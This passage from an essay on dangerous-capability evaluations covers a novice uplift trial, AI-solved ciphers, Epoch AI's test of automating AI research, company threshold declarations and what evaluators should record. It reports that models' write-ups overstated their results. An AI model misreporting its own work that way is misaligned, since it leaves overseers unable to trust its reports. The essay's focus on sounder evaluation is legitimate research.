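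The result is good evidence for the cautious reading, since the novices had to work with their hands. The trial makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it could easily miss a modest one. In a trial of this size with two equal groups, if half of the people without AI finished the tasks, about two thirds of those with AI would have to finish for the difference to be statistically significant.

The models in the trial also date from mid-2025. A similar trial of the same models on unsolved ciphers might have found no effect either, but beginners were solving such ciphers in September 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating its models as High in biology and chemistry, meaning it would no longer assume that novices would get little help from them. That was the company's judgement, not a measurement of people at work. We would learn more about weapons thresholds from repeating the trial with current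 models than from more cipher solutions.

AI research is a useful second comparison because it needs no laboratory bench. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of the improvement it gives. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method.

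So an agent can fail at a task even when the task is entirely digital. One likely reason is that these models did not have someone else's partial answer to build on, as the agents in the four main cipher cases did. The newer models in Epoch AI's test also did better when they had comparable knowledge, although they were better models too.

Originality can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's ten mathematical results were original too. Willison notes that the company published them with formal versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. An agent working on mathematics can therefore test an argument with little effort, while an agent looking for a training method has to run an experiment and interpret noisy results. The comparison is loose, because the two cases involved different models and OpenAI chose which proofs to announce. Still, it suggests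 that an easy way to check results may matter more than a published starting point.

Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. In the formula, this increases the effort of checking, because a person can't rely on the model's own report to know whether it succeeded. An Enigma simulator avoids this problem because it shows either German or gibberish. A beginner who had to rely on the agent's report would sometimes stop too early, with a method that didn't work.

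A single invention test is not enough to show that AI research is safe from automation, and Anthropic has declared its own AI research threshold met. Its policy treats the threshold as met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing of 10 November, which based the declaration on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

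These statements are compatible with Epoch AI's result, which came from older models. They also show a company acting on a forecast because its tests were no longer conclusive. In February, Anthropic had said that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A forecast does not depend on getting the best out of today's model, so it avoids the problem of weak elicitation. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

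### What evaluators could record

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing records that evaluators could supply with little effort. MVUEH is a good example because it is one of the better-documented cases.

| What to record | Why it matters | What is public for MVUEH |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt | Gives the success rate | One success, with other people's failures unknown |
| Human input | Separates the user's skill from the model's | Conflicting accounts; only Leffen has the full logs |
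| Running time | Shows whether a short test would have missed the result | About ten hours |
| Cost | Gives the price of an attempt | Nothing |
| The check | Shows whether repeated attempts are worthwhile | A free simulator gives the answer in seconds |

To count attempts consistently, evaluators would need to decide in advance what counts as an attempt and when to stop it. Otherwise, they will be tempted to leave out runs that "didn't really start". They should also report results for each task, because an average can hide whether repetition helps. If ten tasks have an average success rate of 50%, each may succeed half the time, or five may always succeed while the other five always fail. Repeated attempts help only in the first case.

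Counting messages is not enough to measure human input. "Keep going" and "try the place name from the next message in the log" are both short, but only the second requires knowledge of the problem. An evaluator could keep the full log, sort each message into goals, encouragement, hints and corrections, and then ask whether someone without the relevant training could have written it. The evaluator should also record the operator's background. If Anthropic had described the person behind the HAWK result only as "not an expert", readers could have pictured a complete beginner.

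Evaluators learn most about the effect of running time by testing a model at several time limits. If a model solves no tasks in thirty minutes, two in three hours and six in ten hours, the shorter limits were holding it back, and it may solve even more with additional time. If its score stops rising after the first hour, a short test was probably fair. OpenAI's remark about lower bounds applies to both cases, but the first should worry an evaluator much more.

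Costs should include the model, checking the results, the operator's hours and any software that people built beforehand. With those figures and the success rate, readers could calculate the cost per verified success and check whether it falls within Anthropic's factor of five. The price per attempt isn't enough, because an agent that costs a tenth as much as a researcher per attempt but succeeds once in a hundred attempts costs ten times as much per verified success as a researcher who always succeeds.

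For dangerous tasks, evaluators could publish most of these numbers without revealing how the task is done. A statement that a model succeeded in three of forty runs, with an average of six hours and no hints, contains no instructions. Publishing such numbers would also fill the gap in OpenAI's novice threshold, because readers could see whether the company meant one novice in ten thousand or nearly all of them.

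To test how much the automatic check matters, an evaluator could run the same tasks with and without a check that the model can use as it works, and have people judge the final answers both times. If the success rate fell sharply without the check, the model's ability would probably not carry over to tasks where nobody can check a result quickly. If the rate stayed about the same, the cipher cases would be a much more serious warning.
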